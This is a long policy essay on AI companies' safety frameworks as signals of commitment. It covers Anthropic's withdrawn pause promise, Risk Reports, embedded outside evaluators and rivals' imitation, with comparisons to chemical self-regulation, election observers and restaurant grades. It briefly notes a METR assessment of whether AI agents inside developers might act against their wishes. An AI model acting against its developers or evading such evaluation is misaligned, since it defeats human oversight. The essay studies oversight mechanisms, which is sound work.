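|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
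| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Safeguards that reduce risk at least as much as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The condition is also met if AI progress is running at double its previous best pace, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Version 3.4 clarifies that a steady overall pace does not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This narrows the threshold, so the two clauses about delay would apply later.

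One close rival with weak or unknown safeguards is enough to keep both of those clauses from applying, because Anthropic would not be clearly in the lead and would lack strong evidence that every competitor is careful. Suppose four rivals are close and all are careful, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence of this for each one. If the chances are independent, it would have that evidence for all four only 41% of the time. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

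Exceptions like these weaken the promise as a signal. In the earlier example, a demanding framework cost an uncommitted developer 12. Suppose 1 of that is for writing the document and 11 is the expected cost of having to pause. If an exception releases the developer in half of the cases where it would have to pause, the total falls to 6.5. Some uncommitted developers then copy the promise, and the audience should be only 65% confident that a developer making it is committed. If the promise applies in only a quarter of those cases, the total falls to 3.75, every uncommitted developer copies it, and the audience's confidence returns to its initial 40%.

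The clauses could still change what companies do. If two careful companies both promised to match each other, either could bring the other up to its own standard by going first and proving that it had. But if each waited for evidence about the other, both could keep their existing standards. Karnofsky expects the clauses to have little effect, good or bad. He sees them as a statement of intentions and thinks solving the coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism.

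By July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges, in some cases, according to the Future of Life Institute, because of what competitors might do. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change. OpenAI's exception for careless rivals and Google DeepMind's provision on risk created by competitors both date from 2025, so not all of the weakening was imitation of version 3.0. The companies face similar competition and seem to have drawn similar conclusions.

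### Candour or a broken promise

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could pause as promised, which by its own reasoning would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would give it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and offer something else. They reacted badly at first but came to accept the last option, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment that a company won't follow. They had already thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

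Karnofsky makes a related argument about risk assessment. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, because the required security was out of reach. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but says it was under enormous pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. A company can acknowledge risks more freely when doing so does not force it to slow down or stop.

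Karnofsky also doubts that a company could tell when to stop. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, yet more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects the risk from future models to remain similarly uncertain for a long time. A company that paused during that time might persuade nobody and lose its customers to rivals.

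Critics object mainly that Anthropic let people believe its policy was binding. One recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Others say that people chose careers partly because of the promise, and that if Anthropic meant it to depend on what rivals did, it could have written that plainly. Some think a company that speeds up to match a careless rival no longer deserves to be called cautious. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

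The signalling models show a weakness in the candour argument. A company that sincerely thought a lone pause would backfire would drop the promise, but so would a company that had never meant it. If an observer was 80% sure that Anthropic was committed, and put the chance of dropping the promise at 50% for a committed company and 90% for an uncommitted one, the observer's confidence should fall after the change, but only to about 69%. The change may do more damage to the credibility of Anthropic's future promises, since the company has now shown that it will withdraw a commitment it concludes was a mistake.

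Williams and Freund also think the company could have kept more unilateral promises without much risk to its position. For example, it could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. These promises would have placed little burden on a committed developer, though an uncommitted one could probably have met them too.

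### Risk Reports and roadmaps

Anthropic replaced the promise with two new types of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, and the company will publicly grade its progress toward them. The goals include "moonshot" security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounties. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall risk from its models, including internal models that pose significantly more risk than earlier reports covered, and Anthropic must explain in it why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

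The reports expose Anthropic to criticism that a framework alone would not attract. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. At least 200 employees see the full text, so many people could recognise a misleading public version. Outside review is compulsory if the report covers a highly capable model and the published version leaves out important information, or if the Trust requests it. Anthropic sought a review of its first report, in February, before it had to.

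METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report, then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the public text. It also reviewed that section of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even a well-written framework could not have given readers of the company's report this second opinion. The review also slightly supports Karnofsky's point, since Anthropic allowed an outsider to publish a finding that might once have triggered burdensome obligations.

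There is little sign that rivals copied either document. In early 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to go ahead in a structured way. The institute's July list of each company's progress includes no Risk Report or roadmap from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, though the list is short and later imitation is possible. The law may have reduced the incentive to publish such documents, because much of their content resembles what developers must already send to California every quarter, or to the EU's AI Office if they follow its code.

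Rivals have been more willing to take part in an assessment that someone else organises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Participation could help an observer distinguish these four companies from xAI and the Chinese developers, which were not involved, but not from one another.

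### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers needed to slow model development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay within an hour. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at lunchtime and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that evening. Rivals matched the statement in nine hours, whereas Meta took 17 months to match the first framework.

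Agreeing committed them to very little, because none of them had defined "slow". Amodei limited any slowdown to the lead that American companies have over Chinese ones. Earlier calls for a pause from Anthropic and OpenAI were also conditional. According to the institute, a pause would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms, and neither company offered to go first.

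*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports critics' argument that a joint slowdown could also help the leading companies by freezing their lead. An uncommitted leader might therefore welcome it as much as a committed one. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show they were trying to shape regulation in their favour. Sacks is hostile to regulation, but he was asking for the kind of evidence favoured in signalling models. Altman did offer one visibly costly step. He said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though a company can have several reasons for delaying a share sale.

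In the essay, Amodei also proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators' tasks include verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and examining how it trains its models, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026).

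Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a team from METR had begun evaluating its work. The nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluating it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and desks. About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026).

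That was fast, but imitation may not fully explain it. Anthropic had signed a White House accord whose signatories promised to work with outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. Hassabis had proposed one in July, modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves.

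OpenAI's four assessors each work within an agreed scope, and the company can ask them to delay publication and remove confidential information. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. In an early report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

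METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than saying nothing, because readers know that something is missing, roughly what it is and why. But they cannot check the reasoning, especially since METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Their confidence in the report therefore depends largely on their trust in METR.

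Gyges argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no power that the company cannot take back. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges notes that financial auditors would usually have to withdraw if they had lived with or dated the people they were checking. Olson reports that, for similar reasons, competitors would be unlikely to accept METR as a common evaluator.

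Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. People who review its Risk Reports, and their managers, may not have a financial interest in the company or a family, romantic or household tie to anyone who works there. The rule does not cover past relationships or friendships. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw access seems weaker, because outsiders would learn something if it did so after such a public announcement. A more likely problem, which Bak-Coleman raised, is that evaluators may hope to be invited back.

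Because METR now works inside both companies, it could eventually report which one shows it more and removes less. That would be more useful to an observer than knowing that both have let evaluators in.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Early in 2026, Anthropic lost a contract with the US Department of Defense because it would not allow unrestricted use of its models. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's safety framework covers catastrophic risks and sets no rule on either use, so nobody could have predicted the refusal by reading it.

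The department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. Hours later, OpenAI took the business rather than copying Anthropic. It announced a deal to supply models for classified networks that left broad room for military use.

In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

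This is the strongest signal in the record, because a developer that cared only about revenue would probably have signed. But Anthropic may not have expected the designation when it refused, in which case the refusal is weak evidence of what it was willing to lose. Its decision to keep fighting in court once it knew the consequences is better evidence. The refusal also had commercial benefits that could have offset some of the loss, such as the loyalty of staff and of customers who dislike surveillance. By September, Olson reports, Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $2 trillion, so the refusal had not ruined it.

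The refusal was also narrower than it may sound. The institute counts Anthropic among the companies that once banned military uses and later sought defence work. Its reviewers criticised the company over a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude in that attack, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up money to keep certain limits, but not whether it would give up its place at the frontier to avoid a catastrophe. In the same weeks, it withdrew its promise to do so.

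### The race to the top

Anthropic has always presented its commitments as more than a way to stand out. It hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, and competition pushes others to adopt them. On this view, the aim is for rivals to imitate the leader. If every developer adopted the same high standard, observers could no longer tell committed developers from others, but they would have less need to.

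When one developer lowers its own risk, total risk falls only a little unless rivals copy its measures in substance. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which makes the chance of at least one about 9.6%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.5%, the total falls only to 8.2%. If the other four copy it fully, the total falls to 2.5%, but if they copy only the easy parts and reach 1.5% each, the total is still 6.3%.

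The cases so far suggest that rivals copy quickly when copying is cheap:

| Anthropic's step | First response from a rival | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Call to slow development, September 2026 | Musk, Altman and Hassabis agreed | 1 to 9 hours |
| Evaluators inside the company, October 2026 | OpenAI made similar agreements | About a month |
| First safety framework, September 2023 | OpenAI published one, and Meta much later | 3 months, 17 for Meta |
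| Risk Reports and roadmaps, February 2026 | None known by early 2026 | Not applicable |
| Refusal of the Pentagon's terms, early 2026 | OpenAI signed its own deal | Not applicable |

The pattern matches what the signalling models predict, although five cases cannot establish a rule and embedded evaluators are a partial exception, since letting outsiders in carries some risk. The pattern makes a race to the top less likely, because the steps that would reduce risk most are probably among the expensive ones. The copies can also lack substance, as SaferAI's low scores for most of the later frameworks suggest.

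Steven Adler argued against relying on such a race in an April 2025 essay, saying that developers also need to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices. Competition pushes companies to fix faults that annoy customers, but customers rarely see safeguards against catastrophic risk. Even a race that worked well would leave out any company that chose not to take part, and one such company could cause a disaster.

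Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, which would then bind them to behave well. He now expects a few companies with staff who believe in the work to do something good and visible, such as publishing a frank Risk Report, and others to feel pressure to match it. His new view fits the record somewhat better, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's safeguards and evaluators more closely than most companies matched its framework. The pressure still depends on outsiders noticing whether a report is frank or perfunctory.

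Anthropic has also moved towards Adler's position. In June 2026, The Decoder reports, Amodei wrote that the transparency laws his company had supported were no longer enough. He called for a requirement that qualified outsiders test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a dangerous model. Such a rule would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, because a company that held back a dangerous model would no longer lose the market to a rival that released one.

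## Evidence from other industries and from election monitoring

Safety frameworks have been common only since early 2025, so researchers have had little time to observe how the signal changes as it spreads. Chemical companies, manufacturers and national governments adopted voluntary signals decades earlier, and researchers have measured what happened to them. Other studies examine what raters add in fields where hundreds or thousands of businesses receive grades.

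### A programme that expelled nobody

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. During the 1980s, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The main trade association therefore required all its members to adopt the programme.

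Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not say by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements. The Seoul commitments similarly leave targets and enforcement to the companies.

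King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

Large companies, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. After 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' emissions fell less than two points faster. Some estimates show members improving more slowly than non-members, but the difference is not statistically significant in a model that controls for lasting differences between companies. The evidence that membership did not speed up improvement is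 therefore stronger than the evidence that membership slowed it.

This looks like pooling, or something slightly worse, because membership was weak evidence that a company was dirtier than similar companies. King and Lenox describe the programme as a potential "smoke screen". Without it, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could have learned from the differences. Membership also gave companies some protection, since after an accident they could cite it as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. Clean companies did not leave to distance themselves from dirty ones, so the pool was stable, at least until 1996.

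The study may understate members' progress, because they may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, or improved in ways that emissions data do not capture. King and Lenox also cite research on 16 facilities which found that Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had an environmental programme. That resembles Karnofsky's account of Anthropic, where a framework helped a company that already had staff who wanted to do the work.

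King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees, greatly reduced the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The institute had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to the government's nuclear regulator, and twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Chemical companies had no equivalent, partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish one another. The industry body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed for testing models could face the same restriction.

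A reply to the research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) says that a modernised management system had since replaced the chemical industry's old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King credits the research with helping to reform the programme. He argues that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, suggests that firms rarely provide this discipline themselves because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Similarly, a disaster caused by one AI developer would probably bring stricter rules for all of them.

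### Certificates and invitations to observe

To be certified under ISO 9000, a family of standards for quality management, a company must pass an outside audit. The auditor checks whether the company has documented its procedures and follows them, but does not certify the quality of its products. A badly run company should find the audit harder to pass than a well-run one, and certification can work as a signal only if that is true.

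*The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American manufacturing plants from 1988 to 1998 and found that they grew faster after certification. Operational improvements did not explain the growth, and the effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. Both results suggest that buyers used the certificate as a signal of quality.

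The result fits partial pooling, with the audit and buyers' attention keeping some difference between certified and uncertified plants. But it does not show that certified plants were better. If large customers refused to deal with uncertified suppliers, certified plants would have grown even if certification were unrelated to quality. In Spence's pooled job market, employers likewise pay more for a qualification that everyone can get.

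Listed firms also performed unusually well financially in the three years after their first certificate, although the size and timing of the gain depend on which firms they are compared with. But many experts think the standard has become less effective as certification has turned into a routine requirement. Companies may get certified because customers expect it, and then change little.

Election monitoring is the closest parallel to safety frameworks and went through a similar change. Hyde (2011), in *Catch Us If You Can*, explains this change with a signalling theory and tests it with data on elections and observers worldwide from 1960 to 2006. Governments that were becoming democratic began inviting foreign observers to show that their commitment to democracy was sincere. As the international benefits of appearing democratic grew, other true democrats did the same, until people came to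 believe that all true democrats invited observers.

After that, a government that did not invite observers was effectively admitting that it was not becoming democratic. Leaders who planned to manipulate the vote, whom Hyde calls pseudo-democrats, therefore had reason to invite observers too and risk a negative report. Inviting observers began as a separating signal and ended close to pooling. Safety frameworks followed much the same path among the large American developers, but Hyde's theory explains how a norm can spread without anyone campaigning for it, whereas METR had promoted frameworks and governments had asked companies to publish them. A company that published a framework after Seoul may therefore have been responding to that pressure rather than to concern about how its silence would look.

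When all governments invite election observers, an audience can no longer tell true democrats from pseudo-democrats by the invitation, but it can still learn from the observers' reports. Suppose 40% of governments are truly democratic, and observers criticise 70% of pseudo-democrats and 10% of true democrats. The invitation leaves the audience's belief that a government is truly democratic at 40%, but a clean report raises it to 67% and a critical one lowers it to 9%.

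Observers can also affect the election itself. The clearest example in Hyde (2011), *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, is Armenia's 2003 presidential election. In the first round, the incumbent's vote share was about six percentage points lower at polling stations that observers visited than at those they did not. The visits were close to random, so the most likely explanation is that observers deterred fraud.

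But in The Daily Universe's *Unintentional implications of international election monitoring are concerning* (2012), Hyde says that governments have become less likely to manipulate elections directly and more likely to do so in indirect or hidden ways. She names Nicaragua as one of the pseudo-democracies that have won a democratic rating after inviting observers. An observer's clean report is therefore less reassuring once governments know what observers look for.

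### Restaurant grades and sustainability ratings

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles County, and a month later the county voted to require restaurants to display grade cards in their windows. The health department already inspected restaurants at random, about twice a year. From January 1998 its inspectors also issued a card with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 had to display the score instead of a letter.

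Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results to tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before restaurants had hygiene grade cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in how inspectors scored.

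Some cities in the county let restaurants decide whether to display the card. Scores there rose almost as much, by 3.25 points, although restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory. But revenue in those cities did not differ significantly between grades. Jin and Leslie think diners assumed that a restaurant without a card had not yet been inspected, so a B restaurant could hide its grade without looking bad. This is the obstacle to unravelling described earlier, in which an audience cannot tell who is withholding a result.

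The cards separated restaurants that had previously looked alike, because inspectors visited every restaurant and diners could see the results. But the separation was only partial, because by the end of 1998 about 70% of restaurants scored above 90, so diners learned less from an A than from a B or C. Scores also bunched at exactly 90, probably because inspectors ignored a small violation when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed an A.

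Jin and Leslie also reported that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. That finding has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a record salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness was already falling there. The original method gave almost the same result for neighbouring counties that had not introduced grades. When they added a term missing from the original model, the effect disappeared. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

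Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, stood by their finding that illness declined in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, but acknowledged that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. In response, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, asked whether one county's grades could have cut illness by 20% across the whole region at once. Evidence from New York City is more favourable to grading. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that, after the city introduced grades, Salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. This is a correlation, and other changes in the city could have contributed.

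Restaurant inspectors may also become less strict over time. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The grades clearly influenced diners and restaurants, but it is much less certain that they made people healthier.

Raters also disagree, particularly about something as broad as a company's social responsibility. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from six agencies for 924 companies. The correlation between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with above 0.9 for credit ratings. Investors could therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on which ESG rating they use.

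Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories to find out where the disagreement came from. They attribute 56% of it to measurement, because raters assess the same subject differently. For example, one might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. A further 38% comes from scope, because some raters include subjects, such as lobbying, that others omit. Only 6% comes from the weights raters give each subject. They also found a "rater effect", in which a rater that viewed a company favourably overall tended to score it higher on individual subjects.

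This is partial pooling with a noisy signal. A good rating should raise an investor's opinion of a company somewhat, but companies get mixed messages about what to improve. Nothing in this market has restored a clear difference between companies. Agreement on which subjects matter would help with scope, but raters would still need common ways to measure them.

The same problems appear in ratings of AI developers. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's winter panel both graded frameworks, so their disagreement about Meta and Google DeepMind was mostly over measurement, though a rater effect could have contributed. FAR.AI's jailbreak test differs from both in scope because it covers products rather than documents. Averaging these results into one score would hide what each rater found.

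### What carries over to a dozen AI developers

AI developers differ from chemical companies, restaurants and governments in how often outsiders can check on them and in what they can see:

| Signal | Who sends it | What outsiders can check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care membership | 130 firms in 1990, 160 by 1996 | Each plant's toxic emissions | Every year |
| Invitation to election observers | National governments | How the vote was run | At each observed election |
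| Restaurant grade card | About 20,000 restaurants | Kitchen hygiene | About twice a year |
| Safety framework | 12 developers | The text, released models and whatever the company shows evaluators | No fixed schedule |

The Responsible Care result applies most directly to AI. A developer with weak practices gains the most from looking like everyone else, so it has reason to join a voluntary scheme that nobody enforces. But California can now fine large developers that break their own frameworks, a sanction the chemical programme lacked. Nuclear operators faced a stronger sanction, because their regulator could shut down a plant. No American regulator can yet shut down a frontier model on the grounds that its developer ignored its framework.

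Hyde's history suggests that outsiders can learn little from a developer's decision to let evaluators in once most of its rivals have done so. Evaluators' reports could still distinguish developers if evaluators can publish criticism. Election observers usually publish their verdicts, but Anthropic and OpenAI can remove confidential information from evaluators' reports. If redactions hid most of the unfavourable findings, a clean report would be much weaker evidence than it is in the numerical example.

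A government could afford to place inspectors inside all twelve companies, as it could not with tens of thousands of restaurants. But with so few companies, researchers would struggle to detect favouritism or cheating from the results. Jin and Leslie could see that inspectors were generous because thousands of scores bunched at 90. Developers also have reason to conclude that a model falls just short of a threshold, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic under its old policy, but they would make too few such decisions a year to produce a similar spike.

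Rare, severe harm is harder still to learn from. Even with hundreds of hospital admissions a year, researchers disagree about whether grades reduced illness in Los Angeles, and King and Lenox used emissions partly because chemical accidents were too rare to reveal much about a company. Suppose a committed AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and an uncommitted one has a 3% chance. An observer who starts 40% confident that a developer is committed should be only 45% confident after ten years without a catastrophe. Waiting for results would also be unacceptable when one failure could kill thousands of people.

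Researchers could use smaller, more frequent events as King and Lenox used emissions in their chemical study. Jailbreak difficulty, cheating rates and security incidents can be measured often enough to compare companies, although they reveal little about a company's future restraint. King and Lenox could show the weakness of Responsible Care because American law made each factory's emissions public. California's summaries of AI incidents will be anonymised, so outsiders will not be able to use them to check whether companies with stronger frameworks have fewer incidents.

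Customers also have less reason to reward careful AI developers than diners have to choose clean restaurants. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C grade protects their own health, while a company that buys a chatbot bears only a tiny share of the risk that someone else will use the same model to make a weapon. The company may therefore prefer a cheaper or more capable product even if it trusts the safety ratings. Grades that affect recruitment, insurance or government contracts might have more influence than grades aimed at ordinary buyers.
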